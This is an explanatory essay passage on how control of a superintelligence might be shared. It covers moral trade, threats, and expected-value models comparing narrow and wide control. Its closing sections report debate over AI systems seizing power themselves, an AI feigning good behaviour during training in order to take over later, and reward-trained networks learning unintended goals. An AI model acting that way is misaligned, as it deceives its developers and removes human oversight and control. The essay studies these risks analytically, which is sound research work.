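The group could instead give each member an equal share to use as they like. On average, 5% of the resources would then go to good uses and 1% to cruelty, however many members there were. A single ruler has a 5% chance of using everything well and a 1% chance of using everything cruelly, so on the total view, dividing the universe this way has the same expected value. It replaces a gamble on one ruler's values with a mixture of uses, which is better for people who mainly want to avoid a universe full of torture, or whose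 idea of a great future needs only a few galaxies. To raise the average, the members would have to bargain with one another.

### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both make a small sacrifice and think the trade makes the world better.

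People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a group that supports it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to space in an essay for Forethought. In a version of their example with invented numbers, two groups each own half of the Milky Way and half of all the other galaxies within reach. The first group wants a common-sense utopia close to home, and gets 95% of what it values from the Milky Way and 5% from everywhere else. The second wants as many flourishing lives as possible, so almost everything it values depends on the other galaxies, which contain nearly all the stars. Without a trade, each group gets 50% of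 what it wants. If the first group trades its half of the other galaxies for the second group's half of the Milky Way, the first gets 95% and the second gets almost 100%.

A small minority could gain too. Suppose the group interested in distant galaxies owns only 1% of everything, and the majority gets 95% of what it values from the Milky Way and 5% from distant galaxies. The majority starts with 99% of what it wants. It could let the minority have a fifth of the distant galaxies in return for the rest of the Milky Way and be no worse off, since 95 + 0.8 × 5 = 99. The minority's share of the distant galaxies could therefore rise from 1% to as much as 20%. If the majority instead got 99.9% of what it values from the Milky Way, it would be willing to give up all the distant galaxies.

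Ord points out that two sides will trade only if both prefer the trade to what would happen otherwise. Under narrow control, the ruler already owns everything, so nobody has anything to offer him. He could still make a kind of bargain between his own desires. Ord's example is Alex, who wants to fly to Paris but worries about carbon emissions, so decides to fly and pay to offset twice the flight's emissions. Similarly, a ruler who loved monuments and cared slightly about other beings might find a plan that served both desires, but he could do this only for values he already had.

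Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to such deals is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts and to find good bargains with very little effort. Proving what somebody would have done without the deal would be harder, and people could exploit the uncertainty. Ord mentions a man who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop.

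A trade also only has to improve the future by the standards of the people who make it. Two groups could divide the galaxies in a way that fully satisfied both, and fill them with digital workers whose suffering neither group cared about.

### Why trade might lead to a near-best future

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring everyone to the same values. They think it more likely that some minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, would reach the right moral view and want to devote most of their resources to it. This minority could obtain most of the distant galaxies by trading with people who care mainly about their own surroundings. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely way to reach a near-best future if such futures are hard to reach by accident. Narrow control would probably block it, because a few rulers are unlikely to include anyone from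 the minority.

Forethought's work on moral diversity turns this argument into a simple model with three groups, credited to MacAskill. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. "Easygoers", who are much more common, care mostly about the Milky Way and trade away their claims to everything else for little in return. The bodhisattvas and rivals then divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

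Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and q the proportion who are rivals. With N people in power, the expected value of the future is

V = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The part in brackets is the chance that anybody in power wants the distant galaxies. The fraction before it is the average share that bodhisattvas get when somebody does. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything. If their proportion is d, the result must be multiplied by about (1 − d)ᴺ, the chance that nobody in power is a destroyer.

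Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in 100,000 is a destroyer. The future would then have these expected values, as a percentage of the best possible:

| People in power | Equal shares, no trade | With trade | With trade and destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 18% |
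| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.002% |

Sharing control among more people improves the future only if they can trade. If they can, ten thousand people do thousands of times better than one, because the group will probably include somebody who wants the distant galaxies for a good purpose and can buy them cheaply. Adding people beyond that helps little, and it eventually does great harm if any one person can destroy everything.

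In Forethought's models, the best number of people to share control is between about 10,000 and a million, but Forethought guesses that the true number is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to select bad people. Forethought also thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy everything, since others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

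The result depends heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is. Forethought estimates the proportion of bodhisattvas by multiplying rough ranges for strong commitment to doing good, sound reflection and the right initial intuitions, and gets anything from one person in four to one in a million. The proportion of rivals matters just as much. If one person in ten were a rival, even a million people in power would achieve only about 0.1% of the possible value.

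Once everyone was rich and had satisfied their ordinary wishes, many more people could start to want galaxies for their own projects, and they would no longer sell them cheaply. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists might be about one in 100 of the people who always want more resources. Trade would then leave altruists with only a small part of the distant galaxies. Some groups could still combine their aims. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both. But two groups that each want everyone in every galaxy to worship their own god would have little to gain from each other.

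Even selfish people can sometimes do better by sharing power. Suppose that 200 people have equal shares and all want to help the same beings, but each values a unit of resources at 1 if he keeps it and at 0.01 if it goes to those beings. No one would give anything away alone. But if everyone gives up one unit on condition that the others do too, each loses 1 and gains 200 × 0.01 = 2. Forethought calls the things people jointly fund in this way moral public goods. If m is how much each person values a unit spent on others, the bargain is worthwhile when the group has more than 1/m members. They would also need a way to enforce it, because each would gain most by keeping his own unit while the other 199 gave theirs up.

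Sharing power could also improve the values of the people who hold it, because equals can tell one another when they are wrong, while a dictator may meet only people who depend on him. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of people in power instead of one, provided they spend time together and not just with their own friends and flattering AI.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objects that trade will probably fail too, because of the obstacles Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. He would rather make society reliably better than aim at a near-best future and miss. This is a reasonable objection to relying on trade, but it doesn't favour narrow control, where steady improvement would depend on one person. Moorhouse suggests in the same discussion that some people could still be confident of a great future by their own standards, because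 others would have to give up very little for them to get what they want. He adds that such confidence may be less justified than it appears.

### Threats, bans and races

People who can gain by trading with others can often gain by threatening them too. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob will probably wish Alice had never been there, whether or not he pays, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade are glad to have met.

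Carrying out a few threats could do enough harm to outweigh all the good in the future, as could devoting a small share of resources to cruelty. If each unit of resources spent on carrying out threats did 50 times as much harm as it could otherwise have done good, spending 2% of all resources this way would make the future slightly worse than an empty universe, even if the other 98% did as much good as possible. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they might be less willing to make threats themselves.

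Narrow control has an advantage over shared control, since a ruler without rivals has nobody to threaten him. The size of this advantage is hard to judge. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little about them because learning about threats can make people more likely to make them. They are also unsure whether groups with different values would agree on laws that reliably prevented threats.

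Majorities can do harm without threatening anyone. Will MacAskill observes that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best things money can buy. A future majority might ban kinds of minds or experiences that it found strange, even if those would have been the best part of the future. The group could prevent this by letting each owner do anything with their own share, but that would also protect an owner who wanted to torture people. It would need a rule that banned cruelty but allowed strange minds and experiences, and its members might disagree about which were cruel and which were only strange.

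Competition could also favour the least scrupulous people, which cousin_it fears would happen among rival rulers. Forethought imagines "locusts", who want only to spread through space as fast as possible. If stars belonged to whoever reached them first, everyone else would have to race the locusts or lose the stars, and the race could waste much of what they were competing for. People could avoid this by dividing up space beforehand and letting no one leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. But they would have to be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to leave early.

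### Whether attack or defence would prevail

Herd and cousin_it disagree most directly about what would happen if many people had their own powerful AI. Cousin_it thinks the world could defend itself. If somebody made a virus in a basement, another person's AI could find a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the National Security Agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. He argues that defences improve along with weapons, so small groups remain unable to threaten the whole world. He points out that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now, decades after their invention.

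Herd replies that defence would have to work against every kind of attack, including those nobody has invented yet. He compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could use it to design new weapons or a more powerful AI. The first person to attack might win, so distributing AI widely could reward the most vicious people. Preventing that would probably require watching everyone, and whoever watched them would have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

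A calculation supports part of Herd's argument. If there are 20 independent kinds of catastrophic attack, and defence has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But nobody knows how many such kinds of attack are possible, and defences against one, such as better air filters, may also work against others. Cousin_it thinks the most likely weapons of this sort are ones that copy themselves, such as engineered germs and computer worms, and that the world's defences against these are improving. He accepts that somebody might invent a machine that could destroy everything from a basement, but considers this much less certain than the danger from a few unaccountable rulers.

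His examples also rely on police and a security agency with stronger AI than the attacker's. Herd points out that anyone powerful enough to stop every attack could probably overpower everyone else. Cousin_it's world might therefore protect people from one another but not from the state. He hopes that weaker AI would at least help ordinary people resist the state on a small scale.

Herd prefers fewer controllers partly because more groups building superintelligence would mean more chances for one of them, malicious or not, to build an AI that obeys nobody. He says that without this danger, he would be undecided about whether concentrated power or widespread access was worse.

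Many people could also share control of one superintelligence without each having an AI that can make weapons. One commenter notes that companies already give the public access to powerful AI while restricting dangerous uses, and suggests choosing the restrictions more democratically. The commenter also proposes putting the servers on the Moon, where it would be hard to tamper with them secretly, but admits the idea is undeveloped. Anyone could send requests, but the AI would refuse to help with nuclear or biological weapons. This would avoid much of the danger that worries Herd, although the outcome would still depend on who controlled the restrictions.

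### A leader, a company or a state

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small group with a huge AI workforce could take over existing institutions, or become so rich that those institutions no longer mattered. So it may matter little whether a leader, a company or a state controls a superintelligence, unless the company or state has checks that still work when AI carries out the orders.

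A single leader has no internal checks. If he is one of the 1% who are cruel, nobody else's values will limit the harm.

A company's leaders answer to a board, its shareholders, its employees and the law. Board members often have similar backgrounds, so ten of them may be much less varied than ten people chosen at random. Employees can be a stronger check. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They prevailed because the company could hardly operate without them, but the board could have ignored them if AI had been doing their work. The law would restrain the company only as long as the state remained more powerful than the company.

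A democratic state includes more people with different values, and has courts, a legislature and elections to settle their disagreements. But it also has an army, and its checks on power often depend on people being reluctant to obey orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to follow orders, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. If obedient machines had guarded the doors, the vote might never have happened, and the court might have had no way to enforce its decision.

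A state's voters also represent only part of the world. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a fully democratic American government would leave everyone else dependent on Americans' goodwill, and voters in rich countries have not been very generous with foreign aid. A democratic state is still probably the safest of the three, but only while its institutions control the people who give the AI its orders. A dictatorship is closer to control by a single leader, even if its constitution is democratic.

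### Checks that work without human refusal

With AI in place of soldiers and staff, a leader would not have to worry about strikes, resignations, leaks or mutinies. The chain of command would also have no one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Other checks could survive if developers built them into the AI's rules about whose orders to follow. The AI might require several officials to approve an important order, treat a court's ruling as binding, or stop obeying a president when the term ended. It could do this without good values of its own, as long as it obeyed a procedure instead of a person.

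Suppose that three of five officials must approve any use of force, and that each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for one official acting alone. But if a leader has chosen all five for their loyalty, they may approve whatever he wants.

The same protection would have to cover changes to the AI, since anyone who could retrain the AI on their own could remove the rule. Outside inspectors would need reliable records of the orders it received. Giving a separate body control over the computers' power supply might provide a last resort, as long as the AI didn't also guard that power supply.

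### Ruling for themselves or for the public

Ten people could restrain one another perfectly and still use a superintelligence only for themselves. They might divide the galaxies among themselves, leaving everyone else dependent on their generosity. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because a horrible person would be less likely to get full control. He thinks it would be much better still if the group followed the public's preferences, gathered through a democratic vote or in some other way.

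A group that consults the public voluntarily can stop when it dislikes the answer. The public's decisions would bind the group only if the AI refused any major order that the public had not approved. The group would then resemble trustees, who manage property for other people and can't keep it for themselves.

The result would also depend on how and when people decided. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between giving everyone what they want and combining everyone's best judgement about what is right. Voters may also support a policy mainly to show loyalty to their side. If people bargained over the universe today, most might be satisfied with health, wealth and a pleasant Earth, which would leave the distant galaxies for the few who cared about them. Once the majority were rich, they might demand the galaxies as well. An early agreement could therefore satisfy more people with fewer resources,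 but people would be dividing the universe before they had thought much about what to do with it.

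## Published estimates and a worked calculation

Several people in this debate have given numerical estimates, but none calculated them from data. Herd admits that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises. Habryka wrote *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* quickly and hoped somebody would later make the case better. The estimates are also for different questions, so an average of them would mean very little.

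### What each estimate measures

Herd predicts a 90–99% chance of "good to very good" outcomes if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as they want. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. The ranges add up to 100% at either end, which leaves almost no room for mediocre futures. But he judges a future by whether people would approve of it, and a future they approve of can still be close to zero on the value scale. His estimate is therefore more useful for judging how likely a terrible ruler is than how much the other rulers would achieve.

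Habryka's figure of at least 90% is about Putin. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, feared that Putin might want to have people to terrorise even after long reflection. Habryka replied that he was at least 90% confident that such wishes would not spoil the future if Putin first became wiser with the help of an AI that served him well. Another commenter objected that Putin probably wouldn't reflect well, and that the likely result would be "much dumber" than his considered wishes. Habryka agreed that this was probably true of most worlds in which Putin took control, and said that his argument didn't cover those worlds.

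Ruthenis says he expects less value from Putin controlling a powerful AI than from extinction, which means he gives Putin's control a negative expected value. He gives no probability. He doesn't consider Putin exceptionally evil, and he says he may be too cynical about how many people would still endorse cruelty after reflection.

The critic who replied to Habryka in May 2026 gave a "very rough" estimate that 5–50% of people would value others' suffering for its own sake, meaning they would go on hurting others even after gaining perfect knowledge, control over their own minds and complete safety. The critic expects the share among powerful people to be higher. One commenter thought 5–50% might conceivably describe people who would take revenge on particular enemies, though even that seemed high. The commenter put the share who would want large-scale suffering below 5%, reasoning that the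 world would otherwise look very different.

Another commenter, whose argument closely resembles Herd's, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when nothing threatens them. The commenter raised this figure to about 10% for a ruler, because psychopaths are more likely to seek and win power. In the earlier model of selection, a correlation of 0.2 between a bad trait and success has almost the same effect, raising the share of people with the trait from 1% in the population to 9% among one-in-a-million winners. The same correlation would raise the critic's lowest figure from 5% to about 26%.

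Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a broader set of guesses in 2022. They called a future a strong utopia if it achieved at least 95% of its potential value. A weak utopia fell short of that but still filled the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations, and a weak dystopia was worse than an empty universe. If humanity never built superintelligence and aliens never interfered, Soares's odds work out at about 14% for a strong utopia, 68% for a weak utopia and 1% for a weak dystopia. Most of the remaining probability falls between a weak utopia and a weak dystopia.

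Soares called these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and they don't describe narrow control. His optimism also depended on people being free to leave a failing society and start a new one elsewhere. A ruler nobody could overrule might not allow that. Without that freedom, Soares saw a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars.

### Combining the chances and the values

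A simple formula shows what these judgements imply. Let p be the chance that the ruler is terrible, g the value of the future if he isn't, and b how far below zero a terrible ruler's future falls. The expected value is then

EV = (1 − p)g − pb.

With g = 0.5 and b = 1 as before, Herd's range of 1% to 10% for p gives expected values from 0.485 down to 0.35. The critic's highest figure for p, 50%, gives −0.25.

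The expected value is zero when p = g/(g + b). With g = 0.5 and b = 1, this break-even point is one in three, so even a ruler with a 30% chance of being terrible would be slightly better than extinction on average. But the result changes greatly when g is smaller. The table keeps b at 1:

| Value if the ruler isn't terrible (g) | EV at p = 1% | EV at p = 10% | EV at p = 50% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
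| 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.71 | −0.05 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | −0.01 | −0.45 | 9% |
| 0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.091 | −0.495 | 1% |

g matters just as much as p, though people usually argue about p because they can picture a cruel dictator more easily than a kind one who wastes most of what was possible. When g is 0.5, reducing p from 10% to 1% raises the expected value from 0.35 to 0.485. Leaving p at 10% and raising g to 0.65 has the same effect.

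We can also rearrange the formula to show that the expected value is positive only if

p/(1 − p) < g/b.

The left side is the odds that the ruler is terrible. If g falls to a tenth of its value, the highest odds at which the future is still better than extinction on average also fall to a tenth. Two people could therefore agree about how common terrible rulers are and still disagree about whether extinction would be better. If both put p at 5%, the one who set g at 0.5 would get an expected value of 0.425, and the one who set it at 0.01 would get about −0.04. Ruthenis fears cruelty, but he also expects a selfish ruler to waste most of the universe, which would make g very small, so he could reach his ranking without believing that most rulers would be terrible.

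Even a generous ruler might leave nearly all the stars unused, which is the main reason to expect a small g. Forethought describes an opposing view, "easy eutopia", in which society could reach a near-best future in many ways, even without aiming at a precise idea of what is best. If that were true, g could be close to 1 for most rulers who were not terrible. If only a few kinds of future are near-best, g depends on whether the ruler aims for one of them.

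A small minority of rulers may largely determine g, as well as p. Suppose that one in 20 of the rulers who aren't terrible would create a future worth 0.9, and the rest would create futures worth 0.001. Then g is about 0.046, and nearly all of it comes from the one in 20. The break-even p is about 4%, which is within Herd's range. Doubling the proportion of excellent rulers would almost double g, but doubling the value of the futures the others would create would hardly change it.

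The value of b is also uncertain. It equals 1 only if the ruler's cruelty grows with his resources, and most terrible rulers might torment just the people near them. If only one terrible ruler in ten would spread misery through the galaxies, the average b is about 0.1. With p = 10% and g = 0.5, the expected value then rises from 0.35 to 0.44, but with g = 0.01 it is still slightly negative. People who think suffering matters much more than happiness would choose a larger b. At b = 10 and g = 0.5, narrow control is worse than extinction on average once p exceeds 4.8%.

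### A human ruler or an AI that takes over

An AI might also seize control for itself. Davidson compared this with a human takeover in his January 2025 note, starting with how good people and AI systems are on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. Developers, by contrast, can choose which behaviour to reward, watch an AI throughout its training and monitor its thinking. Davidson found the AI models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

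Davidson is less sure about models trained mostly on tasks such as programming, where an automatic score rewards success. That training might teach an AI to care more about clear plans and efficient use of resources than about people's welfare. If it took over, it could spend much of the future on things of no value to anyone. He still expects some training in kindness to survive, and thinks such an AI would create a large amount of value even if it wasted a great deal.

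But a typical person wouldn't seize control of the world, and a typical AI might not either, so Davidson asks how good the values of a person or an AI would be if they did take over. He drew overlapping curves for the possible values of a person and of an AI. The AI's curve has a higher average but is wider, because we know much less about what future AI will want. A vertical line marks how bad the values of either would have to be for them to seize power, and Davidson considers only the part of each curve on the bad side of that line.

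Some invented numbers show why the width matters. Suppose that people's values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while an AI's have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Only those below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the part below the line is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (−1 − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the fraction of its area to the left of z. The people who seize power have an average of about −1.5, and the AI systems that do so average about −2.8. The AI average is therefore worse than the human one after a takeover, although it is better before we know who took over. If the AI curve were as narrow as the human one, the AI average after a takeover would be about −1.4, slightly better than the human figure.

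Davidson then revised his view, deciding that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they cooperate and respect the law, property and other people's freedom. For an AI, it also depends on corrigibility, its readiness to let people correct it. An AI with excellent goals might take over because power would help it achieve them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

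We can add this correction to the example. Let r be the correlation between restraint and good values, and suppose that the least restrained people and AI systems seize power, in the same proportions as before. The average value of those who take over is then

μ − rσ × φ(z)/Φ(z).

When r is 1, this gives the original results. When r is 0.3, the average is about −0.5 for people and −0.1 for AI, so the AI scores higher. The correlation may also be higher for people, since those willing to seize power are more likely to have dark traits. At r = 0.6, the human average falls to about −0.9. These invented numbers can't settle which takeover would be worse, but they show that Davidson's correction could reverse the result.

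Besides the risk of human sadism and revenge, Davidson gives great weight to competence, because an AI able to seize power would probably avoid enormous mistakes that a person might make. He acknowledges that a person who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have that advice, so this advantage of AI control depends on whether the ruler would follow it.

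One commenter on Davidson's note read the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

### The replies on LessWrong

The commenter evhub argued that Davidson's conclusion is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson replied that the difficulty of alignment obviously affects whether an AI takes over, but asked whether it also affects how bad a takeover would be. Evhub thought it affected both, because an AI whose values developers can't control is more likely to want to take over and more likely to do something worthless afterwards. Evhub might have accepted Davidson's view if developers had kept to training on text and a little human feedback, but expected them to rely much more on rewarding models for results.

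Another commenter went further, arguing that rewards can't distinguish good goals from bad ones in a sufficiently capable AI, because an AI that wanted something terrible would still behave perfectly during training if it expected to take over later. On this view, an AI's kindness today is poor evidence of what it would do with power. A takeover would also add little evidence of bad values, because the commenter already expected them. Davidson's curves would then start in the wrong place, since the AI would have no higher average to begin with.

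Commenters also disagreed about whether people would understand an AI's goals. Davidson thinks that people and AI divide the world into similar concepts, so an AI would probably care about things we could recognise. One commenter objected that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, often learn goals their designers didn't intend. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. Another replied that this shows a network can learn the wrong goal, but people still understand what a ruler is. The first commenter accepted this but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand. That worry is reasonable, though the commenter knew of no strong evidence for it.

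Several people thought the risk of extinction was a better reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, while an AI could kill people as a side effect of many different goals. A sceptic replied to one of them that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. That commenter answered that even a small surviving population could one day build a better world, which extinction would rule out. This reply is weaker if the ruler's control is permanent.

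They also disagreed about whether a ruler would want people for company. One argued that most of our desires beyond physical needs concern other people, whether we want their love or their obedience. The sceptic thought AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and braver than people, so an uncaring ruler might prefer them. If those companions had good lives, replacing humanity with them would be a catastrophe for existing people but might still produce a future with a high g on the total view.

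Another commenter defended human rulers on the grounds that dictators can be dreadful to people nearby, but few have strong wishes about other galaxies. The commenter expected most of the universe to be fairly good, places that could communicate quickly with the ruler to be worse, and places the ruler saw every day to be bad. A reply objected that a selfish ruler might keep those galaxies for himself. In the formula, g is large and b is small under the first view, and both are small under the second.

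### Why Habryka ranks them the other way

Habryka would rather have a future based on Putin's considered wishes than one based on what a current AI model would want after similar reflection. He argues that even bad people share many human values, while most AI systems would end up wanting something very different. An AI's behaviour today might seem kinder than Putin's and still be a poor guide to what it would want after reflecting for a thousand years.

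Habryka's comparison is narrower than Davidson's. He considers models such as Claude or ChatGPT left with nobody to defer to. In a footnote, he adds that both are currently corrigible and would have a decent chance of giving control of the future back to some human. He also assumes that Putin reflects, while Davidson considers people who might seize power and never examine their values. Someone could consistently prefer Putin's considered wishes to an AI's, but prefer an AI takeover to the "much dumber" future that Putin might create without reflection.

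Soares's argument about aliens gives another reason the two writers might reach different rankings. He thinks aliens who share some of our values, including an interest in conscious experience, could create both the best and the worst futures of any non-human minds. Minds that care about nothing we value would more often produce a nearly worthless future. A human ruler shares far more of our values than an alien would, so by the same reasoning a future under his control could be much better or much worse than one under an AI with strange goals.

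Suppose an AI that seizes power has a chance a of creating a future worth 0.5 and otherwise leaves the universe worthless but without suffering, so its expected value is 0.5a. Under the formula, a ruler with g = 0.5, b = 1 and p = 10% has an expected value of 0.35, so the AI is better only if a exceeds 70%. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might believe that, while someone who thinks it is hard might set a at 2% and strongly prefer the ruler. But if g is 0.01, the ruler's expected value is −0.091, and even an AI certain to leave the universe empty would be better. The AI loses that advantage if its goals include something like human cruelty, or if partly successful training makes it keep people alive in misery.

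A commenter on Habryka's essay argues that this is still the wrong comparison. If a ruler has a superintelligence that reliably does what he wants, researchers must have made great progress in alignment. They would then know much more about how to give an AI good values, and could probably do it, but would know hardly any more about how a person would behave with unlimited power. The commenter would therefore hand control to the best value-aligned AI.

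This argument is strongest when somebody can still choose whom the AI will obey. In Davidson's example, the AI that seizes power is at least partly misaligned, whereas here developers would give control to an AI they had successfully aligned. But making an AI obey instructions may be easier than giving it good values, so developers who managed the first might still fail at the second. They would also have to decide which values were good, and their mistakes could become as permanent as a ruler's.
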